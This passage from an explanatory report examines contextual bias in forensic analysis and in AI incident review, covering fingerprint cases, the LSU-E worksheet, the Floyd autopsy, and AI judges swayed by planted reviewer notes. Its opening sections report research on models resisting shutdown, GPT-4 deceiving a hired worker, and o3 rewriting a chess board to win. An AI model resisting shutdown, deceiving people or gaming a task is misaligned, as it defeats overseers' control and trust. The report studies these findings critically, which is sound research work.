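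Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including a quick look at the files, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. That difference may be why Gemini complied every time in one experiment and 84% of the time in the other, under similar instructions.

The two groups disagreed less about a survival drive than their titles suggest. One of the Palisade researchers, replying to a reader's comment, wrote that they had come to think it a poor explanation for the models' resistance. The groups differed more over what the effect of clearer wording means. Some resistance remained with Palisade's wordings, which also worked less well than DeepMind's own when DeepMind tried them. Google DeepMind took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording,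 and therefore that the test is weak evidence about self-preservation. But it is also a reason not to rely on a clear instruction to make a model stop.

A critic commenting on the DeepMind post preferred another explanation, that the models do work out that staying on helps them finish the task but give explicit instructions more weight. Both explanations fit nearly all the results, so rereading the same transcripts is unlikely to show which is right. Palisade later published a longer paper covering more models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an outside assessment, accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve other models count against widespread resistance.

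None of this shows that either group was biased. They used different wordings and different definitions of compliance, so even people with no expectations could have reached different conclusions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda narrowed the dispute by turning their reading of the transcripts into a prediction and then trying their new wording on two models they had not used to develop it.

### Expectation in research on AI scheming

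A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, makes a broader accusation of bias. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Some researchers who taught sign language to apes noted their animals' most impressive signs, such as "water bird" from a chimpanzee who had just seen her first swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace initially hoped to prove that apes could learn language, but when he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

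Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a visual puzzle. Fewer mention that a researcher suggested the hiring service and browsed the web on the model's behalf. A study of models that cheat at chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main finding for o3, that it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

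They also propose a control for the shutdown tests, in which a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts the same way it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown result is weak evidence of anything sinister.

These are good criticisms of method, but the evidence that expectation caused the faults is circumstantial. Summerfield and colleagues point to researchers who worry about dangerous AI, belong to a close-knit community, and use methods that leave room for interpretation, but they did not show the same transcript to researchers with different expectations. Sceptics can misread evidence too. Summerfield and colleagues report in one place that models that used a hint mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases, and in another that they failed to mention it in 20–30% of cases. The second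 version makes the omission look much rarer, which suits their argument, though a single error doesn't prove bias.

### People reading interpretability results and AI answers

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, and their results often need a good deal of interpretation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses a case in which an interpretability tool supported an existing explanation rather than producing a new one. In such a case, expectations can easily affect how someone reads the result, because they already know what a supporting result would look like.

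Whether contextual bias affects people who investigate AI models is largely untested. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that a fluent but wrong explanation misleads its reader. It acknowledges that it did not test this on anyone, and suggests that even ten participants would help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) studied how a reader might use interpretability results to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, but used another AI model in place of a human reader.

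The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends asking people to predict a model's behaviour or find the cause of its errors, with and without an explanation. It warns that such studies are expensive and that the results may depend on the participants' expertise. These studies would show whether explanations help people, but detecting contextual bias would also require varying what the participants believed beforehand.

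In the closest experiments on people, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) asked members of the public to check GPT-4's answers and told them that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, half of the 192 participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

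Everyone in the online study had seen the model's answer before starting their own research, so the rise in confidence may have come from expectation or from misleading web pages. The participants were also laypeople judging the answers of a 2023 model. An engineer reading an agent's transcript knows much more, but may also have a firmer theory about what happened.

### Post-mortems that changed their explanation

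Companies' accounts of their own failures sometimes describe an early explanation that turned out to be incomplete. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Users began complaining in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, and three overlapping faults were responsible.

The first fault, from August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Updates on August 25 and 26 introduced two more. A routine change on August 29 then made the first fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on August 29 with that day's change. They were still learning about the faults two weeks later, when an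 entry in Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added another model to those affected by the second issue.

The third fault went back the furthest, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words.

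The engineers acted too confidently on an explanation that was later revised, but nothing in Anthropic's account shows that their earlier belief distorted how anyone read the evidence. The precision mismatch was real, and the workaround had hidden the evidence of any other fault. The deeper fault also came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether the debugging tools were on, so engineers with no theory might have missed it for just as long. To establish bias, a reviewer would need to know what evidence the engineers had at the time and how someone without their theory would have read it.

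### AI judges that receive another reviewer's verdict

Researchers can make that comparison directly with AI investigators. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether another agent completed its task. The judges received the agent's full transcript and could run code, inspect files and query databases. Each judge assessed a run three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a note saying a domain expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

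The false note overturned some correct verdicts for all four judges on all five sets of tasks, and up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts in the worst case. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the run because of the note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

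A note claiming that the agent had made a particular kind of error had much more effect than a note asking to check for that error. Notes also had more effect when they came from an expert than from an earlier AI judge, and when they said "definitely" instead of "might".

Part of the flip rate must be ordinary inconsistency, because a judge may change its verdict on a hard case even without a note. Majority votes reduce this inconsistency but don't eliminate it. The tests of safeguards on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, give a rough idea of how much of the flip rate is due to inconsistency.

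| Safeguard | Correct verdicts a false note overturned | Wrong verdicts a correct note fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that checks failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

With the best safeguard, only 5% of correct verdicts changed, so inconsistency probably explains no more than about 5 of the original 18 points. The safeguard also made the judge less likely to accept a note that was right. On these figures, the safeguard is worth having if the judge's own verdict is right more than about 58% of the time when a note contradicts it. Brown and colleagues would prefer a safeguard that lets the judge accept a note once its own investigation has confirmed it, but only about a third of the useful corrections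 came from better investigation.

Seeing a previous score can also bias an AI judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes adding a random low score attributed to a previous judge. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw one. The largest drop was 0.7 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate also fell by 22 percentage points. Not all of this is due to the number, because the models were also told that the text was a revision and which attempt it was. The effect was smallest for code review. In a separate test on a company's own data, a wrong earlier label flipped about 10% of correct judgements.

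When several AI reviewers work together, their opinions can influence both the work and its assessment. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) therefore separates changes in an answer from changes in the judge's rating of it. Without that separation, reviewers who have persuaded one another could appear to have agreed independently.

### Reassurance is harder to resist than alarm

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave AI models short pieces of code, along with notes from an analysis program, and asked them to look for security holes. They knew the right answers because they had a vulnerable and a repaired version of each piece. They planted two kinds of false note: false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms that an existing check was missing.

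Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same parts of the code. This deals with inconsistency better than counting changed verdicts, because their earlier analysis found that even neutral changes to the instructions flipped about as many verdicts.

False assurances reduced the share of real vulnerabilities that the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms. This suggests that it could catch most of the false assurances but usually had not checked them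 during the audit.

Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern on four of their five sets of tasks (all but a set of software repairs), where a note claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than a note claiming success. The results may differ because Liu and Gao's alarms named a specific check in a specific place, which the model could look for, while a general statement that an agent has failed gives a judge nothing specific to refute. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) notes that an AI auditor may also be influenced by who wrote the code, finding fewer vulnerabilities if it came from a long-standing contributor and more if it came from a newcomer.

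In an incident review, the equivalent of an assurance is a statement that a control was working. OpenAI's safety case from before the September 20 incident contained two such statements, one about network isolation and one about monitoring. An AI reviewer that reads the safety case before the logs may never check either claim.

### AI fault-finders with no hint at all

An AI investigator can also settle on a theory of its own. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models alerts from failing cloud software and asked them to trace the fault. The 16 common reasoning failures they list include anchoring, which they define as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. They included no misleading hint, so the anchoring is evidence of poor searching, not of contextual bias.

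One of their results is still relevant to deciding what evidence an investigator should see. The records of calls between services were genuine evidence, but leaving them out often improved the models' accuracy. The models tended to focus on these calls and ignore other connections between components. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a fault-finding system that tries to limit early fixation by having several AI analysts work in separate sessions with different methods.

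Instructions can also lead an AI investigator to expect a particular finding. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for techniques that look for hidden behaviour in models, tells the AI auditor in one prompt that someone has planted a misaligned behaviour and that its job is to find it. This is reasonable in an exercise where the statement is true, but in a real review it would push the auditor towards finding a problem even if there was none.

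### How far the resemblance to people goes

A confident verdict from an apparent authority can influence both people and AI judges, even when they have the evidence in front of them, but the error seems to happen at different stages in the two. The FBI examiners in the Mayfield case came to see features in the Madrid print that were not there. In 67–75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion in its own words, then gave the opposite verdict. Smaller models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the panel of three AI models that classified the changes had the correct answers and included one of the two Claude judges. If the shares are roughly right, someone who reads the judge's reasoning can catch many of these errors, which is rarely possible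 with a human examiner's report.

The two Claude models, the stronger judges, changed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations, although this may be because harder cases took longer. Brown and colleagues also found no sign that more capable judges were less susceptible to bias.

Instructions to ignore context did not work on Dror's fingerprint examiners and have had inconsistent results with AI judges. An instruction not to defer worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a similar warning did not reduce the effect of earlier scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. The best wording Liu and Gao tried raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the sample they used to choose it, but by only about 8 points on new code, a gain that could have been chance.

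Liu and Gao also had deepseek-chat record a verdict before it saw the notes, then reconsider it after reading them. This raised accuracy under false assurances by only 5 points, because the auditor could still change its verdict after reading a false assurance. On the same sample, accuracy rose by 13 points when a separate step checked each claim against the code and showed the auditor which ones were false. This second method raised accuracy by 12 points in a later test on new code, but by only 6 points with another model, a gain too small to rule out chance.

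## Deciding what the analyst may see, and who decides

The simplest way to stop case information from influencing an analyst is to withhold it. But few analysts can work knowing nothing about a case, so somebody has to decide which facts each of them needs. Forensic scientists have developed a test for deciding this, and some laboratories give the job to a person who does not analyse the evidence.

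### The test of task relevance

The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Department of Justice, defined task-relevant information in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015). Information is task-relevant if an analyst needs it to draw conclusions about the question at hand by correctly applying an accepted method to the physical evidence chosen for examination. Information that fails any part of this test is task-irrelevant, even if it is true or useful.

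A confession is not relevant to a fingerprint examiner's task, because it has nothing to do with comparing prints and anyone can draw a conclusion from it without fingerprint training. The commission gives a harder example, in which another examiner has already identified the suspect's print on a different item from the same crime scene. Although this information is about fingerprints, the examiner learns nothing from it about the ridges in the second print. It only supports an inference about where the suspect went, since a person who touched one item may well have touched another. An examiner does need to know that a print came from a curved surface, because the curve may have distorted it and could explain a difference between the two prints being compared.

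William Thompson, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, helped to draft the commission's document. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, also gives the test in mathematical form. Let H be the proposition that two items have the same source, A the proposition that they have different sources, and E what the examiner observes in them. The examiner has to judge p(E|H), the probability of seeing those features if the source is the same, and p(E|A), the probability of seeing them if it is not. A piece of contextual information, CI, is task-relevant if it changes either probability:

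p(E|H, CI) ≠ p(E|H) or p(E|A, CI) ≠ p(E|A)

Suppose the police collected a suspect's shoe six months after someone left a shoe print at a crime scene. Six more months of wear make some differences likely even if that shoe left the print, so the delay changes p(E|H) and the examiner should know about it. A confession changes neither probability, because two prints from the same finger will look alike whether or not the suspect has confessed.

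The same fact can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another. Witness statements may help someone at a crime scene decide what to collect and which tests to order, and may later help an expert explain to the police what the results mean together. They are generally irrelevant in between, when an analyst interprets a single test. In an AI incident review, someone deciding which logs to preserve may likewise need to hear theories that would bias a reader of the transcripts.

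### Counting the same evidence twice

Even true and useful information can do harm when an expert sees it, because a court that also receives it directly will count it twice. Suppose that before any evidence, the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 100. A witness then identifies him, and an examiner reports fingerprint evidence against him. The identification is 10 times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent, and the fingerprint evidence is 50 times more likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the court can multiply the odds by 10 and by 50, which gives 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

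Suppose that the examiner heard about the witness first and, without realising it, included the identification in the assessment of the print. The examiner then reports a factor of 500 instead of 50. The court multiplies by 10 for the witness and by 500 for the print, and reaches odds of 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

| What the examiner knew | Factor reported for the print | Court believes the witness | Court later rejects the witness |
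|---|---|---|---|
| Only the print | 50 | 83% | 33% |
| The print and the witness's identification | 500 | 98% | 83% |

The last column shows what happens if the witness turns out to have lied. The court can drop the factor of 10, but the lie still accounts for most of the print report's strength. The court would put the probability of guilt at 83%, when the print alone supports only 33%.

The factor of 500 correctly measures the combined strength of the witness and the print, not the strength of the print alone. Such a figure can make the examiner more accurate but the court less accurate, which Thompson and others call the "criminalist's paradox". An incident report has the same fault if it presents an engineer's suspicion and a reading of the transcript as two separate findings when the person who read the transcript had already heard the suspicion.

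### How a lower threshold weakens a match

Most American fingerprint examiners report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result rather than a number, and they decide for themselves how much similarity is enough for an identification. Context can therefore change the report by lowering the amount of similarity the examiner considers sufficient, even if the examiner sees the same features in the print.

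Thompson estimated the possible effect with a model fitted to the results of a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. The model places each pair of prints on a scale of perceived similarity. Pairs from different fingers average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Pairs from the same finger average 3.52, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The examiners' answers fitted an identification threshold of 2.97, at which an identification is about 500 times more likely for prints from the same finger than for prints from different fingers. If an examiner lowers the threshold to 2.75, that ratio falls to about 250, and at a threshold of 2 it falls to 38.7.

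The ratio falls so quickly because false identifications are very rare to begin with. Under the model, lowering the threshold from 2.97 to 2 produces about a third more true identifications but about fifteen times as many false ones.

Thompson then added a simplified court. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect, and acquits if the witness does not identify him or the examiner excludes him. If the witness identifies him and the print is inconclusive, the chance of conviction is 50%. Lowering the examiner's identification threshold from 3 to 2, and the exclusion threshold by the same amount, raises the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62% to 74%, but also raises the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%.

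Whether that is a good trade depends on how many suspects are guilty and how bad each kind of error is. Thompson scored a correct verdict as +1, acquitting a guilty person as −1 and convicting an innocent person as −10.

| Share of suspects who are guilty | Score with a threshold of 3 | Score with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 33 |
| 50% | 54 | 40 |
| 90% | 31 | 47 |

When nine in ten suspects are guilty, the lower threshold gives better results overall. The same is true if the examiner lowers the threshold only after hearing that the witness has identified the suspect, because in this model the print can affect the verdict only when the witness has done so. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, use Thompson's model to answer the persistent argument that context makes examiners more accurate. They are right that lower thresholds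 put more innocent people at risk, but they do not mention that overall results can still improve.

The result also depends on the penalty of −10. If convicting an innocent person counted as only −1, the lower threshold would also score higher when half the suspects are guilty, by 68 to 61. Courts have long treated a false conviction as much worse than a missed one. AI developers have no such tradition, and missing the real cause of an incident could be worse than fixing something that was not at fault.

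Thompson gives three reasons why examiners should still not adjust their thresholds to the case. They hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, who may give an incomplete or slanted account. Weighing the whole case is not their job. And whatever is gained by adjusting the threshold harms innocent suspects. A legal system that wanted to convict more readily could instead change its rule for conviction, and everyone could see that change.

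The model shows how damaging a shift in an examiner's threshold would be, but not how far a confession or a witness moves it. Thompson acknowledges that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases. Some European laboratories avoid thresholds by having examiners report how strongly the evidence supports each proposition. An examiner who has heard about a witness might still overstate that support, so Thompson recommends that laboratories consider withholding irrelevant context whichever way they report.

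### Rating information with the LSU-E worksheet

The commission's test settles what to do with a confession, but it helps less with information that is both necessary to the analyst and highly suggestive, such as the suspect's own fingerprint. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka proposed a method for such cases, linear sequential unmasking–expanded (LSU-E), intended for any kind of expert decision. Each piece of information is rated for biasing power, objectivity and relevance, and the ratings are used to decide what the expert should see first.

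Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these criteria into a worksheet. The user writes down a piece of information and its source, then gives it three ratings from 1 to 5:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information could push an analyst towards a particular conclusion.
- **Subjectivity** is how far different people could take it to mean different things.
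- **Irrelevance** is how far it is from what the task requires.

High ratings are bad on all three scales, and information with high ratings should reach the analyst late or not at all. The user also explains the ratings and describes any steps taken to limit the harm. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest ratings for many common kinds of information.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
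|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranked results of a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The type of crime, or photographs of the scene | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The suspect's verified alibi | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A colleague's conclusion about the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
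| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Evidence that another analyst is examining | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Which side hired the analyst | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The ratings can change with the case. A clear crime-scene sample should get a 1 or 2 for subjectivity and a very poor one could get a 5. The type of crime matters little to a fingerprint examiner but a great deal to someone interpreting bloodstains.

Ratings of biasing power do little to distinguish one kind of information from another. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate 16 kinds, and all but the crime-scene sample get a 4 or 5. The kinds differ mostly in their irrelevance rating, which separates a suspect's fingerprint (which the examiner must eventually see) from a confession (which the examiner never needs).

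Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could set cut-off scores and never show analysts anything rated above them. They leave the choice of scores open, and no one has validated any. A careless choice could make the work impossible. For example, a laboratory that withheld everything with a biasing power above 3 would withhold the suspect's fingerprints from the examiners who have to compare them.

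The published ratings are judgements informed by research and are not calculated from measured effect sizes. Some of the research is also weaker than the worksheet suggests. All the studies listed for case information are said to have demonstrated its effect, but Hall and Player's fingerprint experiment and Kerstholt's study of shoe prints, both on the list, found none.

The rating for a colleague's conclusion may not hold in every field either. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes an experiment in which 46 bloodstain examiners from five countries each judged how 12 stains had formed. The researchers had made the stains, so they knew the answers. Other scientific evidence and information from the investigation influenced the examiners, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. The ratings are a reasonable starting point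 for discussing what to withhold, but they are not measurements.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues applied the worksheet to the Mayfield investigation to show how it would work in a real case. They begin with the print from Madrid, which was not very biasing in itself but was open to several interpretations, so other information could easily influence how an examiner read it. They recommend that the examiner analyse the print and write down the results before looking at anything else.

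The database search needs a more elaborate precaution. The examiner has to see the candidates, but the computer's ranking suggests which is the best match. Quigley-McBride and colleagues propose that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates before passing them on. The examiner would compare them with the Madrid print and record a conclusion before seeing the ranks and similarity scores. An examiner who then changed the conclusion because of the scores would have to document and justify the change.

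Shuffling the list would have removed the influence of the ranking, but Mayfield's print really did resemble the one from Madrid and could still have stood out. Recording the features of the Madrid print first would have given better protection, because the examiners could not then have added features from Mayfield's print without leaving a trace.

Whoever completes the worksheet has to know the information to rate it, so an analyst who gives a confession a 5 for biasing power has already read about the confession. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from the American research centre that funded the work, recommends applying LSU-E before information reaches the analyst. It says the method is also effective at any later point because it makes analysts aware of what could influence them, but this is doubtful, since awareness is poor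 protection against bias. A worksheet completed after the analyst has seen the information is still a useful record for other people, but withholding information from the analyst requires somebody else to read it first.

### The case manager

In some laboratories, a case manager who knows the whole case decides what information each analyst receives and when. In the arrangement the National Commission on Forensic Science describes, the case manager talks to the investigators, chooses which items to examine and assigns them to analysts. Analysts receive only the information relevant to their task, and may learn the rest after recording a result.

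Information can easily reach analysts without going through a case manager. Quigley-McBride and colleagues warn that even a seemingly innocuous conversation with a police officer or lawyer can contribute to bias, and they recommend that someone screen communications before analysts receive them. The commission recommends programming a laboratory's computer system so that analysts cannot open police reports or witness statements until they have evaluated the evidence. No barrier can remove context that is part of the evidence itself, as when a bite mark shows that the crime was violent.

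Many forensic scientists have objected that these methods are impractical. Between 2014 and 2018, Thompson and his team interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They found that methods dismissed as impractical in one laboratory were sometimes working well in another. Some laboratories got through cases faster because examiners no longer studied irrelevant details. These are managers' own accounts, and managers have some reason to speak well of a system they introduced, but the accounts are good evidence that the system can work in a busy laboratory.

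Few laboratories have published accounts of how they do it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite three, on insects found on bodies, bloodstain analysis, and firearms examination in Dutch casework (Mattijssen and colleagues, 2016). The Dutch example is useful because firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases by eye, much as fingerprint examiners compare ridges.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States, is independent of the police. Albright and colleagues report that its staff also test examiners with fake evidence made to look like real casework. Somebody has to know which cases are real and keep that from the examiners, so the tests depend on a separation of roles much like the one between case managers and analysts.

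Such arrangements were still uncommon when Thompson helped survey American laboratory directors for the commission. Of the 488 members of the directors' professional society, 174 replied. Most recognised contextual bias as a potential problem, but they disagreed about the best remedy, and most of their laboratories had no procedure for managing context. The share of all laboratories with a procedure may have been even lower if directors interested in the subject were more likely to reply.

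Small laboratories cannot spare someone to manage cases full-time. The commission suggests rotating the role and notes that even two analysts can do this, each managing the cases the other examines. The arrangement takes few extra resources, but it works only if the two avoid discussing their open cases, which may be difficult if they share an office.

The case manager who protects analysts from bias has no such protection, because the manager hears every theory about the case before deciding what to test. A mistaken theory can therefore still determine which evidence anyone examines. A written record of what each analyst received, and of what nobody examined, at least lets someone else check those decisions. The record may also help the analysts in court. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert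 had followed procedures for managing context.

### Work that needs context

Fingerprint comparison is an easy case for these methods because the task is narrow. Other experts have to work out what happened, so it is harder to say which information they don't need.

Bloodstain analysts disagree about which context is relevant to their work. Thompson's team showed analysts stains from real cases, offered them pieces of context and asked whether each was relevant. Some thought their job was to infer from a stain's features how the blood had landed there. Others thought they should also use witness statements and medical reports to reconstruct what happened at the scene. The team recommended that laboratories keep the two kinds of conclusion separate, so that a reader can tell what the stain alone shows, but it did not try to settle which view was right. New Zealand's main forensic laboratory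 tried out a procedure based partly on this work and planned to extend it to other kinds of evidence.

Forensic pathologists, who investigate causes of death, have an even stronger case for being given context. In *Cognitive bias*, a presentation to the National Academies, Dror accepts that they cannot do their job without it, and says the same of digital forensic examiners and crime scene investigators. But he objects that pathologists have never agreed on which context is legitimate. For example, they have not decided whether they may consider who brought a dead child to the hospital or what neighbourhood the child came from.

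Dror's own research on the subject caused a bitter dispute. In 2021 he and his co-authors published a study in which 133 medical examiners read an autopsy report on a child and decided how the child had died, as The New Republic describes. The study suggested that racial bias affected such decisions. According to The Banner, nearly 90 professionals signed a rebuttal that called the suggestion "absurd" and demanded a retraction. Dror says the journal had another statistician check the analysis, and that the statistician found it correct. But correct statistics cannot settle what a pathologist ought to consider, and the test of task relevance cannot clearly settle it either until the profession agrees on what an autopsy should determine.

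### The autopsy of George Floyd

The best-known argument about withholding context concerns the autopsy of George Floyd, who died in Minneapolis in May 2020 after a police officer, Derek Chauvin, knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. A bystander's video of the restraint spread around the world, but the pathologist who did the autopsy chose not to watch it beforehand because, in words Dror quotes, he "did not want to bias" the examination. He watched it later and ruled the death a homicide.

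Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, argue that the pathologist should have watched the video before the autopsy. They accept that investigators might usefully withhold some facts, such as the race of the people involved. But they regard the events before a sudden death in custody as the starting point of the investigation, and say no one should hide them from the pathologist at any stage. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease, but no injury to the airway that would indicate strangulation. Someone who knew only these findings might have attributed the death to the drug or the heart disease, because a body does not show how long a person knelt on it.

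In their paper on LSU-E, Dror and Kukucka said more cautiously that the pathologist should have considered whether the video might "guide the autopsy more than bias it". Dror later went further, using the case in his presentation to the National Academies as an example of applying LSU-E incorrectly.

Others apply the same method and reach a different answer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) recommends that a pathologist examine the body first, because it is objective, relevant and minimally biasing. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, also says that experts should always begin with the actual evidence, but he counts video recordings as objective evidence and would have a detective watch them before reading witness statements. In a death like Floyd's, both the body and the video are evidence of what happened, and the three LSU-E criteria do not determine which should come first.

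Under the commission's test, the video is task-relevant if the question is whether the restraint caused the death. It shows where the force fell and for how long, which changes what a pathologist should expect to find in the body, just as a curved surface changes what an examiner should expect in a fingerprint. It also helps the pathologist decide which tissues to examine, a decision that has to be made early because an autopsy cannot be fully repeated. But if the question is only whether a particular place on the neck is bruised, the video is irrelevant, and a pathologist who has seen it may be quicker to call a faint mark a bruise.

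The pathologist's choice therefore had a benefit, but he risked failing to examine something he could not examine later. A case manager could have reduced that risk by watching the video and requesting particular dissections without saying why, but the request itself would have been a hint. A medical examiner's office could avoid giving hints by doing the same full set of examinations after every death in custody, though some of that work would be unnecessary.

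Freeman and Strömmer also propose a test for which facts are biasing. They ask the reader to imagine the same events with different people, in which a large black man kneels on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman who has a prescription for fentanyl. If nobody would hesitate to call her death a homicide, then Chauvin's job, Floyd's race and build, and the illegal source of the drug should not have affected the ruling on Floyd's death.

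The idea is useful, but this example changes too many facts at once. A person's size may affect whether someone else's weight can stop them breathing, so size could be medically relevant in a way that race is not. Changing one fact at a time would be a better test, though it would still take a separate argument to show whether each fact should matter.

### When the context comes from an interested party

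Experts can see some context without seeing all of it. *How Deep is the Scandal at Maryland's Medical Examiner Office?*, published by The Appeal, describes what can happen when much of the information comes from the people under investigation. The Appeal's reporters analysed a database of 1,313 deaths in custody in Maryland between 2003 and 2020, and read more than 50 of the autopsy reports. Some of the opinions in those reports repeated police statements word for word, including statements by officers who were suspects in the deaths.

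One of these deaths was Tyrone West's in 2013, after officers beat and restrained him. The official report said he had reportedly struck an officer, a claim that no video confirmed and that had no bearing on the medical cause of death. Detectives attended the autopsy, and the medical examiner later testified that they had informed her account. She also testified that she had reviewed witness statements but left them out. Two independent autopsies concluded that West had suffocated because of the position officers held him in.

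The Appeal selected many of the reports because they looked questionable, so the reports cannot show how common the problem was across the office. But they do show that who supplies the context can matter as much as what is withheld. An examiner who accepts whatever the police offer lets the police decide what is relevant. In an AI incident review, a developer's staff would have similar power if they alone chose which records reviewers received.

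A later review does not necessarily correct for information the original analyst never received. After police arrested Freddie Gray in Baltimore in 2015, several witnesses saw officers shackle his legs and throw him headfirst into a van, where he became silent and motionless. The medical examiner never received their recorded statements, and guessed that the fatal injury had happened while the van was moving. When Maryland later began an audit of deaths in custody, the attorney general's office told The Appeal that the auditors would rely on the same information the medical examiners had used.

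## Examining the evidence first and revealing the rest in order

A case manager can permanently withhold a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but not the suspect's fingerprint, which the examiner has to compare with the one from the crime scene. Sequential unmasking delays such necessary information. The analyst first studies only the trace evidence and records an initial finding, and then sees the reference material and whatever else the task requires, in a set order. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards this approach partly because of the Office of the Inspector General's findings on backward reasoning in the Mayfield case.

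*Commentary on: Lockhart J.J., Satya-Murti S.* (2017), by a researcher who helped develop a later version of sequential unmasking, objects to treating the method as another name for blinding, as some writers do, because it also fixes the order of the work, from the evidence to the suspect. An examiner who follows this order sees the same two prints as any other examiner, but records what the crime-scene print shows before seeing the suspect's.

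### The 2008 protocol for DNA

Eleven scientists and lawyers proposed the protocol after meeting in Washington in December 2007 to discuss bias in DNA testing. *Sequential Unmasking* describes the following steps.

1. The analyst interprets the crime sample alone, deciding which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed some of their variants.
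2. The analyst writes down which variants would include a person as a possible contributor and which would exclude them.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and works out again what the remaining contributor could look like.
4. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would fit that description.
5. The analyst sees the suspect's profile and checks whether it fits.

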